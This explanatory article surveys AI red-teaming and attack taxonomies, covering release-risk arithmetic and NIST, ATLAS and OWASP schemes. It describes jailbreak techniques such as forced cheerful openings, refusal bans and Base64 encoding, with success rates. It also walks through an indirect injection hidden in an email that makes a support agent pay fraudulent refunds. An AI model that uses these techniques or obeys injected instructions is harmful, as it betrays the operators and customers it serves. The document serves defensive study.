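# Red-teaming and attack taxonomies in assessing the risk of deploying AI systems

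## What red-teaming tests and what a release decision needs to know

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. In artificial intelligence (AI), the system is usually a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate text) or a product built around one. Failure means doing something the developer wanted to prevent, such as giving instructions for fraud, leaking a customer record, or sending an email nobody asked for. Developers red-team their systems before release and cite the results when they argue that release is safe enough. Testers often use an attack taxonomy to decide what to try and to report what they covered. The taxonomy sorts attacks into families that work by the same means or exploit the same weakness.

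The term "red-teaming" is used loosely. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines AI red-teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. A US presidential executive order on AI defined it in nearly the same words. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) objected that the order left open most of what a tester would need to know: which failures to look for, who should take part, with what resources, and what should happen to the findings. The paper compared six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria. A developer's statement that it red-teamed a model therefore carries little information without further detail.

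The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) begins with the Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators test classified systems. NIST's glossary entry for *red team*, the official US computer-security definition, still describes a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an enterprise. Two papers from 2022 applied the practice to language models on a large scale. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to attack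 another. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 crowdworkers and collected 38,961 attacks.

### The parts of a test

The models in those two experiments are long obsolete, but tests today have the same parts. The *target system* is the system being attacked. Perez and colleagues attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

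A *threat model* states who attacks, with what goal, access, knowledge and resources. Ganguli and colleagues specified little of this. They gave crowdworkers a short list of example topics and asked them to make the assistant "behave badly". About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks, so the data mostly reflect their ingenuity. A threat model for a release decision can be much narrower. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a "novice" attacker with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. For access, NIST distinguishes attackers who can only send queries from those who can alter documents the system will read, tamper with its training data, or change the model itself.

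The attack success rate, the share of attacks or attack goals that count as successes, depends on the *attack* as much as on the target. Perez and colleagues first had their attacking model write half a million questions without any special training, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for questions that drew such replies, and in the most aggressive setting the rate on the same chatbot passed 40%. By then, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker had settled on a single pattern that worked. The success rate can rise further when testers use *adaptive attacks*, which they revise in response to how the target and its defences behave.

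A *safeguard* is any measure that prevents or limits harmful use, from training a model to refuse certain requests to closing the accounts of people who keep making them. The *judge* is the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Perez and colleagues used a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text, and they warned that a flawed classifier can miss whole kinds of failure. Ganguli and colleagues let the attackers rate their own success from 0 to 4 and left "harmful" undefined because they considered the concept subjective. The two teams measured success differently, so their totals are not comparable.

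Two kinds of attack are common. One is the *jailbreak*, in which a user's input gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Suppose a bookshop instructs its chatbot never to give away the ending of a mystery novel. A customer asks for a diary entry in the detective's voice, dated the day after the case closed, and the entry names the murderer.

In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker puts hostile instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. (An agent is a program that takes actions towards a goal as well as producing text.) For example, a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, tells any AI system to finish by recommending a certain pizzeria, and the summary does so. The user is the victim and may never notice. NIST attributes the weakness to the fact that language models receive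 data and instructions through the same channel, so text that an attacker plants as data can work as a command.

Both techniques can lead to more than one kind of harm. NIST observes that the methods for getting around a model's restrictions are often the same regardless of which misuse the developer wanted to prevent. An attack family therefore differs from a hazard category, which is a kind of harm that could result, such as fraud or leaked data, no matter how someone caused it.

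### Other tests, other questions

Several other tests also supply evidence for release decisions, and readers of a developer's safety report can easily take one for another.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Can someone who is trying make this system fail, despite its safeguards? |
| Fixed benchmark | How does the system score on a set of items that stays the same for every system? |
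| Penetration test | Can authorised testers break into this computer system, and by what route? |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Which harmful tasks could the model carry out or assist if nothing held it back? |
| Human uplift study | How much better do people perform a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with the model than without it? |

In practice, red-teaming overlaps with benchmarking and penetration testing. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners who build or evaluate red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke failures. Ordinary benchmark datasets instead measure accuracy or task performance. But once other developers run a published set of hostile prompts unchanged, it has become a fixed benchmark, because nobody is adapting the prompts to the target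 any more. Feffer and colleagues cite an older usage in computer security in which a red team models an adversary and maps where a system might be vulnerable, while penetration testers actively try to find the vulnerabilities. By that usage, much of what AI companies now call red-teaming is closer to penetration testing.

The difference between red-teaming and a dangerous-capability evaluation matters most for release decisions. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer who first evaluates a version of the assistant trained to answer every request. If that version cannot help anyone do serious harm, the developer can argue that the assistant is safe because it lacks the ability, and a jailbreak would be more embarrassing than dangerous. If it can help, the argument for release has to rest on the safeguards, and red-team results matter much only in this case. Testing what a model can do also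 doesn't establish uplift. A model may give a correct and complete answer that its user could have found in a library or cannot put into practice. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

### Four quantities

Deployment risk, in its simplest form, is a product:

expected harm per year = *N* × *s* × *u* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attacks that people attempt in a year, *s* is the share that get past the safeguards, *u* is the probability that a successful attack leads to a harmful act that would not have happened otherwise, and *h* is the average harm from such an act. In an invented fraud scenario, people attempt 10,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, 1% of the successes lead to an additional fraud, and each fraud costs $50,000. That makes 200 successes, two frauds and $100,000 of expected harm. A better filter that halves *s* also halves the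 expected harm. But if word of the remaining weakness then spreads and attempts quadruple, expected harm rises to $200,000, twice the original figure, even though the system is now harder to attack.

The formula treats its terms as independent, but they often aren't. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a simple procedure that turns any question into one the model answers as if it had no restrictions. Once somebody publishes one, later attackers need no skill, so attempts and success rate rise together. An average for *h* also hides a lot of variation when most successful attacks do trivial damage and a very few do enormous damage.

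Red-teaming shows *s* directly, but only for the attacks the testers tried. It gives a partial view of *u*. Testers can read what the model produced or watch what an agent did in a test environment, and Clymer and colleagues propose grading each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. Uplift studies and expert judgement are needed to assess whether a real attacker could use that answer to carry out a harmful act. Red-teaming reveals almost nothing about *h*. It doesn't count real attempts either, but it can give a clue about *N* if the testers record their time. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, each tester's log becomes a curve of harmful requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer then compares the aggregated result with an estimate, which must come from outside the red team, of how long a novice would persist.

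Risk modellers have divided the problem similarly, but they define success differently. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. There, "success" means a completed cyberattack on a victim, whereas *s* above measures success in getting past an AI system's safeguards, which may be only one early step towards such an attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) offers a way to connect the two. Its model of attacks on large corporations splits one step into the probability that the attacker has access to the needed capabilities and the probability of success given that access. A safeguard on an AI system would presumably affect the first probability.

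Estimates by Murray and colleagues suggest that a decision based on success rates alone leaves out much of the risk. They built nine cyberattack scenarios and estimated the effect of AI on each. In seven, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above a baseline with little or no AI use, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. For one scenario, they also asked nine security experts for two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the probabilities of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, but a red team is also worst placed to estimate the number of attempts and the damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. The four-part split is useful even without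 those figures, because it requires whoever argues for release to state an assumption about each term.

### The system is what gets released

The email assistant shows why testing the model alone is not enough for a release decision. If the assistant can only read and summarise, a successful injection just gives the user an odd sentence about pizza. If the same model can also send mail, an injection that works equally often could forward the inbox to a stranger. The model and *s* are unchanged, but *u* and *h* are much larger. NIST notes more generally that an application may insert a model's output into a web page or run it as a command with no human watching, and that each such connection gives attackers another opening.

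Safeguards are also largely outside the model. Clymer and colleagues list six for their hypothetical developer, of which only refusal training is entirely within the model. The others are identity checks on customers, classifiers that screen requests and answers, account bans (with reports to the police in serious cases), cash rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and daily fixes for newly discovered weaknesses. A developer who publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, gives up most of these other safeguards, and attackers can then retrain the model to remove the refusals too. The users are also part of the system, because a tool for a hundred vetted engineers and a free public chatbot attract different attackers in different numbers.

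Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming concentrates on models and neglects the products, organisations and people around them. They want red teams to start work when a system is first proposed and to ask whether the problem needs AI at all. In interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, practitioners' idea of risk similarly tended to leave out the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. Testing models by themselves is still defensible because, as NIST notes, a small number of general-purpose models underlie a wide range of applications, so a weakness in one can spread to products its developer has never seen. A model-level test is useful evidence about a component, but it is misleading to present it as a result for a finished product with different tools, filters and permissions.

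The decision-maker has several options, which affect different terms of the product. Releasing the system as planned means accepting the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Restricting access, for instance to customers whose identity the developer has checked, reduces *N* and changes who is attacking. Adding safeguards usually lowers *s*, though withdrawing an agent's permission to send mail lowers *u* and *h* instead. Delaying release achieves little unless someone uses the time for repairs and further tests. Refusing to release the system removes its own contribution to risk but leaves whatever risk already existed, which is why Clymer and colleagues count only the difference between the risk with the system and the risk without it.

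The hypothetical developer also keeps reviewing the release decision after deployment. The red team keeps looking for vulnerabilities, and if the estimated risk approaches a preset threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access. This plan works only while the developer controls access, because nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have copied them.

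## What attack taxonomies classify

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that talks to customers in a chat window and handles the shop's support inbox. It can look up any order and refund up to $200 without approval. An email arrives about a broken kettle. Below the complaint, in white text on a white background, the sender has hidden an instruction to refund three other customers' orders to the sender's gift card. The agent carries it out.

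This attack could go into a taxonomy in several places. Its purpose was to make the agent work for someone other than the shop. The attacker needed an email address but no knowledge of the model. The instruction arrived by email after the agent was deployed. It was in hidden text, and it worked because the agent treated a stranger's email as an instruction to follow. Each of these descriptions is accurate and groups the kettle email with different attacks. Taxonomies differ largely because they are organized around different descriptions.

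### Ways to sort an attack

In most taxonomies, an attacker's *goal* is the property of the system that the attack damages, whatever the attacker's motive. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists four goals. An attack on availability keeps other people from using the system. An attack on integrity makes the system serve the attacker's ends, as the kettle email did. An attack on privacy extracts information that the system holds or can reach. The fourth goal, misuse, applies to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

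*Access* is what the attacker can touch, from the query box to the model itself. The kettle attacker could touch one email. *Knowledge* is what the attacker knows about the model, and it is separate from access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing, and grey-box attacks lie in between. Someone who downloads an openly published model can study it completely and still have no way into a shop's agent built on that model except the inbox. Studying the model may still help, since some attacks worked out on open models also succeed against closed ones, as Vassilev and colleagues note.

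Unlike access, which describes the attacker, the *point of entry* is the part of the system that the attack comes through. It may be the chat window, the inbox, the training data, or a component that the shop took from a supplier. The *stage* is whether the attack happens during training or once the system is in service. Some attacks span both stages. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a chosen phrase appears, and must later trigger the backdoor with that phrase.

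The last two axes are the *technique*, which is what the attacker does, and the *weakness*, which is why the technique works. The kettle email used one technique and exploited two weaknesses. The model did not separate instructions from data, and the shop let the model pay refunds without approval. Fixing either weakness would have prevented the theft, so the weakness axis matters most to whoever repairs the system.

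### Attack families and hazard categories

Of these axes, the attacker's goal comes closest to describing harm, but it doesn't classify the harm itself the way hazard categories do. A successful attack on integrity could result in a harmless sentence about pizza or an emptied bank account.

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an automated red-teaming system from Microsoft Research, lists risk categories (what can go wrong) separately from attack strategies (ways to construct a test). Even there, the separation is hard to maintain. Indirect prompt injection appears both among the default risk categories, near goal drift and loss of human oversight, and in the library of attack strategies. The paper also lists jailbreaks as a risk, alongside hallucination (a model's making things up). This overlap makes results hard to add up. If a report gives one success rate for "prompt injection"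 and another for "data leaks", a leak caused by an injection could be counted in either or both.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) points out that many filters look for categories of harmful content. When an attacker spreads a jailbreak over several messages, each one can look innocent until the last, so sorting by harm alone gives the filter little to detect while the attacker is still steering the conversation. The paper therefore sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they work: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation (such as claiming to be an administrator), cognitive overload (such as burying the request among other tasks), obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning.

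A red team needs both kinds of list. The grid below combines them for the shop's agent. A tick means the attack family could plausibly lead to that harm.

| Attack family | Undeserved refunds | Leaked confidential data | Abusive or dangerous text | Agent out of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in the chat window | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Indirect prompt injection by email | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Poisoned training data | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
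| Extraction of the agent's hidden instructions | | ✓ | | |

Some of the ticks need explaining. An injected email can put the agent out of service by giving the model a very long task or forbidding it to use one of its tools, as Vassilev and colleagues describe. The third row assumes that the shop retrains its agent on old support conversations, including some that an attacker wrote to influence the training. A phrase planted in them could then work as a jailbreak for anyone who knows it. Extracting the hidden instructions exposes the shop's refund rules, which might help a fraudster later but doesn't by itself cost the shop money.

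Twelve of the sixteen cells have a tick. A team that tried only jailbreaks and checked only for abusive text would have tested one of the twelve. It could truthfully report that the agent never wrote anything abusive, even though the kettle email would still work.

The grid is specific to this shop. If the chat could open only the signed-in customer's own orders, a jailbreak there could leak little. The rows also depend on the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a report by Microsoft's AI red team, gives the example of hostile instructions in an unusual encoding. A large model may be able to read and obey them, but testing them on a small model that can't read the encoding would probably waste the team's time.

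### The main schemes and their units

NIST's taxonomy has the most systematic axes for classifying attacks. Vassilev and colleagues first separate generative AI from predictive AI, which assigns labels or forecasts numbers. Within each, they sort classes of attack by the goal served and the access required. They deliberately list a class under several goals when it can serve them all. Indirect prompt injection, for example, has a single identifier but appears under availability, integrity and privacy, and direct prompt injection appears under all four goals. The index is less consistent in listing supply-chain attacks alongside the goals, since that heading names a route into the system.

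NIST deliberately limits what its taxonomy covers. The taxonomy excludes conventional attacks on the computers that run the model and failures that need no adversary, such as inaccuracy. It doesn't distinguish kinds of misuse, so jailbreaks for a rude poem and for weapons advice belong to the same class. NIST also doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because it considers that too dependent on context. A NIST label therefore describes how an attack works but gives almost no information about how harmful it would be.

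MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue called ATLAS. It lists techniques, each a single step in an attack, and groups them under tactics. Bullwinkel and colleagues use "tactic" to mean a high-level stage, such as reconnaissance, and "technique" to mean a method of achieving an objective, such as scanning a network or jailbreaking a model. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) give 15 tactics and 66 techniques for the September 2025 version, the first to label each technique by how much evidence there is of its use. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, gives 16 tactics and 84 techniques, presumably for a newer version. Fourteen of those 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATT&CK is much bigger, with 227 techniques in its section on company systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

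A catalogue of steps is useful because it can describe a whole attack in order. When MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, it mapped the attacks to ATLAS and drew the resulting sequences. It could then identify the techniques attackers relied on most, which are good places for defenders to intervene. MITRE (2026) has separately drafted playbooks for rehearsing attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

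ATLAS covers only part of what a red team may find. In one of the Microsoft report's five case studies, the team attacked a video-processing application through an outdated component and described every step with ATT&CK numbers, because none of them depended on a weakness in the AI. In another, the team used role-play with a chatbot and gave the technique a name but no ATLAS number.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, classifies risks to applications and publishes short lists of those that developers should deal with first. Zhang and colleagues give four examples from the list for applications built on large language models. Prompt injection is a technique, sensitive-data disclosure is a harm, supply-chain exposure is a point of entry and excessive agency is a weakness. In the 2025 edition, excessive agency means that an application gives its model more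 functions, permissions or independence than the job requires. Mixing these categories is fine for a developer's checklist, but it makes the list a poor basis for counting incidents, because one incident can match several entries.

OWASP's separate list for agentic applications (2026) starts with the hijacking of an agent's goals and the misuse of its tools. It ends with rogue agents, which may do harm without an outside attacker. Both lists stop at ten entries, so a risk missing from them may be real but have ranked lower. Neither has an entry for hate speech or advice on weapons.

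AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, classifies harmful responses. Version 1.0 has twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy, and specialised advice on subjects such as medicine. Dangerous advice goes into the same category whether the user asked for it outright or extracted it through an hour of role-play, so the categories don't distinguish between attack techniques. They also concern what a model writes, whereas the harm from an agent that pays out money it shouldn't lies in the payment rather than the accompanying message.

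### The kettle email in three schemes

| Scheme | Where the attack goes | What it has for company |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection, under violations of integrity | A web page that makes a chatbot give a false summary |
| ATLAS | Prompt injection, as one technique in a sequence that ends with the loss of money | A user's own image with hostile instructions written across it |
| OWASP | Prompt injection, and also excessive agency | An agent that deletes files it never needed permission to touch |

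These differences affect what a red team would report. A team using NIST's classes would record one successful attack. A team using OWASP's list would record two findings, one about the injected text and one about the refund permission. A team using ATLAS would describe several steps, at each of which the shop might have stopped the thief. If the shop then required human approval for every refund, the OWASP entry for excessive agency would no longer apply. The NIST class would stay the same, even though the attack could no longer steal anything unless the person approving refunds made a mistake. AILuminate has no category that fits the kettle email well. The nearest, non-violent crimes, covers answers that would help somebody commit fraud.

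Even the NIST entry requires judgement. Vassilev and colleagues call an injection direct when the attacker is the system's primary user, and indirect when a third party plants the instructions. The sender of the kettle email was posing as a customer, and the agent exists to serve customers. The attack was therefore direct if the customer counts as the primary user, but indirect if the shop does, because every incoming email is then outside material. Classifying it as indirect seems better here, because the victims were the shop and three other customers, and because this reading leads the shop to distrust the whole inbox. But another red team could in good faith classify it as direct, and the two teams' figures for "indirect prompt injection" would not be comparable.

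### Recording a finding on several axes

Microsoft's red team doesn't try to choose one axis. Bullwinkel and colleagues fill in five fields for each finding:

- the system under test
- the actor whom the team is imitating
- the tactics, techniques and procedures
- the weakness
- the impact

In this scheme, a procedure is the list of steps someone else would need to reproduce the attack. For the kettle email, the system is the support agent together with its inbox, order records and refund tool. The actor is a fraudster with an email account. The technique is indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection, and the procedure would specify the wording of the injected prompt and where the sender hid it. The weakness field can list both the model's confusion of data with instructions and the missing approval step. The impact is the money lost.

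Each field can hold several entries, so the scheme can describe complicated attacks. It also covers cases that NIST excludes, since the actor may mean no harm. In one of the Microsoft case studies, the actor is a distressed person talking to a chatbot. In another, the actor is an ordinary user of an image generator, and the team sent each prompt 50 times to see which gender the system gave to a secretary or a boss. Teams can also use the fields to order their work. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with the impact and working backwards to the attacks that could produce it. A team that starts from a favourite technique may spend its time on failures that would do little damage in that product.

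The weakness field is the least informative. In three of the five case studies, the entry is some version of insufficient or improper safety training, from which a reader learns little more than that the attack worked. The team acknowledges that it has little insight into why a given prompt draws a harmful answer or which other prompts would do the same. A classification by cause would fill this gap if the causes were known.

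### Two proposed causes of jailbreaks

The most influential attempt is *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which starts from how developers train language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train it to follow instructions and, in safety training, to refuse certain requests. *Jailbroken* proposes that jailbreaks exploit two faults in this process.

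The first is *competing objectives*. The model has learned several aims that usually agree, and the attacker creates a case in which they conflict. One technique is to ask for a harmful answer and require that the reply open with a cheerful agreement. The opening is harmless, so a model trained to follow instructions will tend to write it. In ordinary writing, a refusal would be very unlikely to follow such an opening, so pretraining pushes the model to continue with the answer. Wei and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with 32 harmful requests. The technique worked on 22% of them, but on only 6% when they replaced the cheerful agreement with a plain greeting. A second technique, forbidding the usual vocabulary of refusal, worked on 25% of the requests, and on none when they reversed the rules to encourage apologies.

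The second fault is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can understand requests in forms that it never learned to refuse. The main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 apparently learned it in pretraining, but its safety training probably contained few or no harmful requests in that form, and it answered some that it would have refused in plain English. Rare languages, simple ciphers and words broken into pieces can get past safety training for the same reason.

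In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues still use the split between competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, but only for jailbreaks that people write by hand. They put role-play and refusal suppression under competing objectives, and ciphers and translation under mismatched generalisation. Their list of direct attacks has two other groups, attacks that a search algorithm discovers and attacks that another model generates. These groups describe how an attack was produced, so the taxonomy would not record which fault an automatically discovered jailbreak exploits, even though it may well be one of the same two.

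The split is less well supported as an explanation. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of the commercial models they attacked, and they described their confirmation as indirect. Their comparisons show that the particular wording matters, but not which fault was responsible, because a list of rules against apologising is also unusual text that safety training may never have included. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. It tries to refine the split by considering which domains of language each stage of training covered.

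*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers newer evidence for mismatched generalisation. The idea is that a model may resist several techniques individually but fail when an attacker combines them, because safety training covered nothing like the combination. That is plausible, but combining techniques can also increase the pressure on the model to be helpful, which the same paper classes under competing objectives. The success of a combined attack is therefore compatible with either cause.

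The two causes suggest different repairs, which offers a better test. If an attack works because safety training never covered some form of text, then covering it should help. If it works because the model's objectives conflict, Wei and colleagues argue, the problem is what the training rewards, and more examples won't fully fix it. But in their own tests, every role-play attack failed on Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model of the same period that had apparently been trained against harmful role-play. Those attacks were supposed to exploit competing objectives, so targeted examples seem to have worked. Yet the model also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, which suggests that it had learned to reject the format without getting better at resolving the conflict. It also remained vulnerable to other attacks of both kinds.

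Classifying attacks by cause gives a red team a reasonable way to choose what to try next, but it is a weaker basis for claims about coverage. A claim that a model resists "attacks by mismatched generalisation" would refer to an open-ended set, since there is always another form of text to try.

### Attacks that fit more than one family

In one of the strongest early jailbreaks, Wei and colleagues combined the cheerful opening and the ban on refusals with a Base64 encoding, so that the attack drew on both causes. On Claude v1.3, which developers have long since replaced, the cheerful opening alone worked on none of the 32 requests, the ban on refusals alone on 16%, and the encoding alone on 38%. The combination worked on 66%. Classifying it under its strongest component would credit Base64 with successes that Base64 did not achieve alone. It would also hide any contribution from the cheerful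 opening, which had no success by itself.

An attack can also combine techniques in sequence. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which a team first injected prompts in a less common language, which revealed the names of a product's internal functions. The team then injected another prompt that made the system write a script to call those functions, and running the script extracted private user data. No single label describes that sequence, and each step was useful only because of the others.

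The sensible solution is to allow several labels per attack. Giarrusso and colleagues did this by hand for 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, in which 48 master's students attacked a small Italian language model. The conversations averaged about three hostile prompts, and the annotations recorded which techniques occurred together. With several labels per attack, the percentages for each family can add up to more than 100%. If, hypothetically, 60% of successful attacks used impersonation and 50% used persuasion, at least 10% used both, and the percentages wouldn't show how much either technique contributed. Finding out requires testing the techniques separately and together, as Wei and colleagues did.

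Simple attacks can also change families depending on whether a taxonomy sorts them by surface form or by cause. Asking a model to avoid long words and asking it to answer in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, are the same technique by surface form, because both are instructions about how the answer should look. Wei and colleagues separate them by cause. They put the ban on long words under competing objectives, because a model's refusals tend to be formal and would be hard to write in short words. They put unusual formats such as JSON under mismatched generalisation, because safety training may not have covered them. But their results table calls one attack a JSON version of "style injection", their name for banning long words.

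The same happens with distractors, where the attacker hides a request among many unrelated ones. Wei and colleagues class these as another case of mismatched generalisation. Giarrusso and colleagues put them under cognitive overload, because they think the clutter draws the model's attention away from its restrictions, and keep a separate family for encodings and other disguises. A team that found such an attack would get a different count of families depending on which paper it used. Neither placement is wrong, but the papers disagree about why the attack works, which matters to someone retraining the model. Someone building a filter only needs to recognise the clutter.

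Even a single team can classify similar attacks differently. In two of Microsoft's case studies, a user jailbreaks a model, once by writing instructions across an image and once by assuring the model that nobody would be harmed. Microsoft lists the first under ATLAS's technique number for prompt injection and the second under the number for jailbreaks, so a count of its jailbreaks by technique number would miss the first.

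## How attack taxonomies are built and revised

An attack taxonomy can start from a threat model, a collection of attacks, or a record of incidents. Most taxonomies draw on more than one, but the main source affects which attacks they are likely to miss.

### Starting from a threat model

Builders who start from a threat model work downwards from the attacker and the system, and they need no example attacks to begin. For the shop's support agent, which paid out refunds because of an instruction hidden in an email about a kettle, they could proceed like this:

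1. State what the attacker wants and can touch. A fraudster wants refunds and can write to the inbox.
2. List what the attacker could change about an email, such as its wording, its apparent sender and its attachments.
3. Make a family for each change that could by itself lead the agent to pay.
4. Compare the families with known attacks, and add or split families where an attack doesn't fit.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, built a taxonomy of prompt injections by holding the attacker's request fixed and asking what else in the injected text could make a model comply. They describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions and define one class of injection for each. For example, a fraudster seeking a refund could format an email to look like a message from the shop's own software, which changes the apparent source of the text, or write that the manager has already approved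 the refund, which changes the reason to comply. The six classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. The six decisions are a simplified account of how models behave, as Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge, so their number could change as people learn more about models.

Working down from general categories can reveal attacks that nobody has reported. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) sorted attacks from 932 papers into a grid of four targets and six techniques. They took the targets from STRIDE, an established checklist of threats to software, and defined each technique by the kind of defence it gets past. The most detailed level has 507 categories. The papers contained no examples of 106 of these, which the team added from the wider security literature or by reasoning about threats. One is an injection through a calendar invitation, which a red team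 could now test. The list doesn't show how many of the 106 would work. Working downwards also left a gap in the grid, which has no category for stealing information through indirect injection, although Iyer and colleagues count two benchmarks as testing this.

### Starting from collected attacks

Builders can also start by collecting attacks, then group the similar ones, name the groups, and revise the names when new attacks don't fit. Giarrusso and colleagues combined this method with categories from earlier papers. Their students each had two hours to attack the Italian model Minerva-7B on nine tasks, which included getting it to reveal a hidden word and getting it to produce dangerous information. The team then used these attacks to refine the categories.

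Of the 1,364 conversations, 185 succeeded. Some conversations did not fit any of the seven families. In 110, the students just asked, without using any technique, and succeeded seven times. In another 51, they relied mainly on strings that other researchers had found with search algorithms. These succeeded 12 times, and their 23.5% success rate was higher than that of any of the seven families. The team put them in a separate category for automatic attacks because the families are defined by how a prompt works, not by how it was found. The students had no time or computing resources to search for such strings themselves, so a taxonomy built only from what they invented would have omitted the most successful group.

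Software can do some of the grouping when there are too many attacks to read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report by the company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), analysed a public competition that produced over 60,000 successful attacks on AI agents. The analysts converted each successful single-message attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then linked each attack to any of its 100 nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 is the maximum. They only linked attacks aimed at different behaviours, such as leaking a medical record and overcharging for insulin, so that a shared topic alone would not create a group. Each set of linked attacks became a cluster.

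These clusters are mostly templates that an attacker can reuse by replacing the harmful task. They are narrower than families, because a threshold of 0.9 finds near-copies and would probably separate two differently worded versions of the same trick. Damianakis and Psounis had this problem when they clustered 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks. Templates that used the same techniques shared a cluster 98% of the time if they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time if they came from different ones, which is less often than templates picked at random. The clusters followed each benchmark's wording even though the embedding model had been instructed to represent how an attack was constructed. A person still has to decide which clusters belong to the same family.

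### Starting from incidents

Each case study in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue divides an attack into steps and matches them to techniques. If a step matches no technique, the catalogue may be missing one. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), a set of release notes, introduced technique pages with examples drawn from these steps. The catalogue grew from 15 case studies and 30 techniques at that time to 33 case studies and 66 techniques by September 2025. Not all the techniques came from incidents, since MITRE imported several from ATT&CK.

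One case study describes data theft through the AI assistant in Slack, a workplace messaging service. Damianakis and Psounis reclassified this incident along with twelve others, and found that it used an instruction worded as a statement and a fake error message. They observe that in many of the incidents, the decisive trick was how the attacker delivered the text or kept it hidden. Their taxonomy deliberately leaves this out, but a step-by-step case study can include it.

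Incidents are a biased sample because somebody has to notice and disclose them. Only one of the thirteen involved disguised text, or two if documented variants count. Damianakis and Psounis found disguised text in 69% of a sample of attack templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. OWASP faced a similar bias when it ranked risks for its 2026 list. According to the security vendor Invicti, OWASP kept prompt injection in first place despite thin incident data because of what OWASP calls a "defense effect". Low counts may mean that defences are stopping attacks, so demoting the risk could encourage developers to remove those defences.

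### Coverage

A taxonomy should have a place for every attack within its stated scope. Damianakis and Psounis tested their six classes against 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. They placed 779 in at least one class and judged that the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal, so none required a seventh class. This is reasonable evidence that the classes cover known attacks, but the same two people designed the classes and decided which categories were out of scope.

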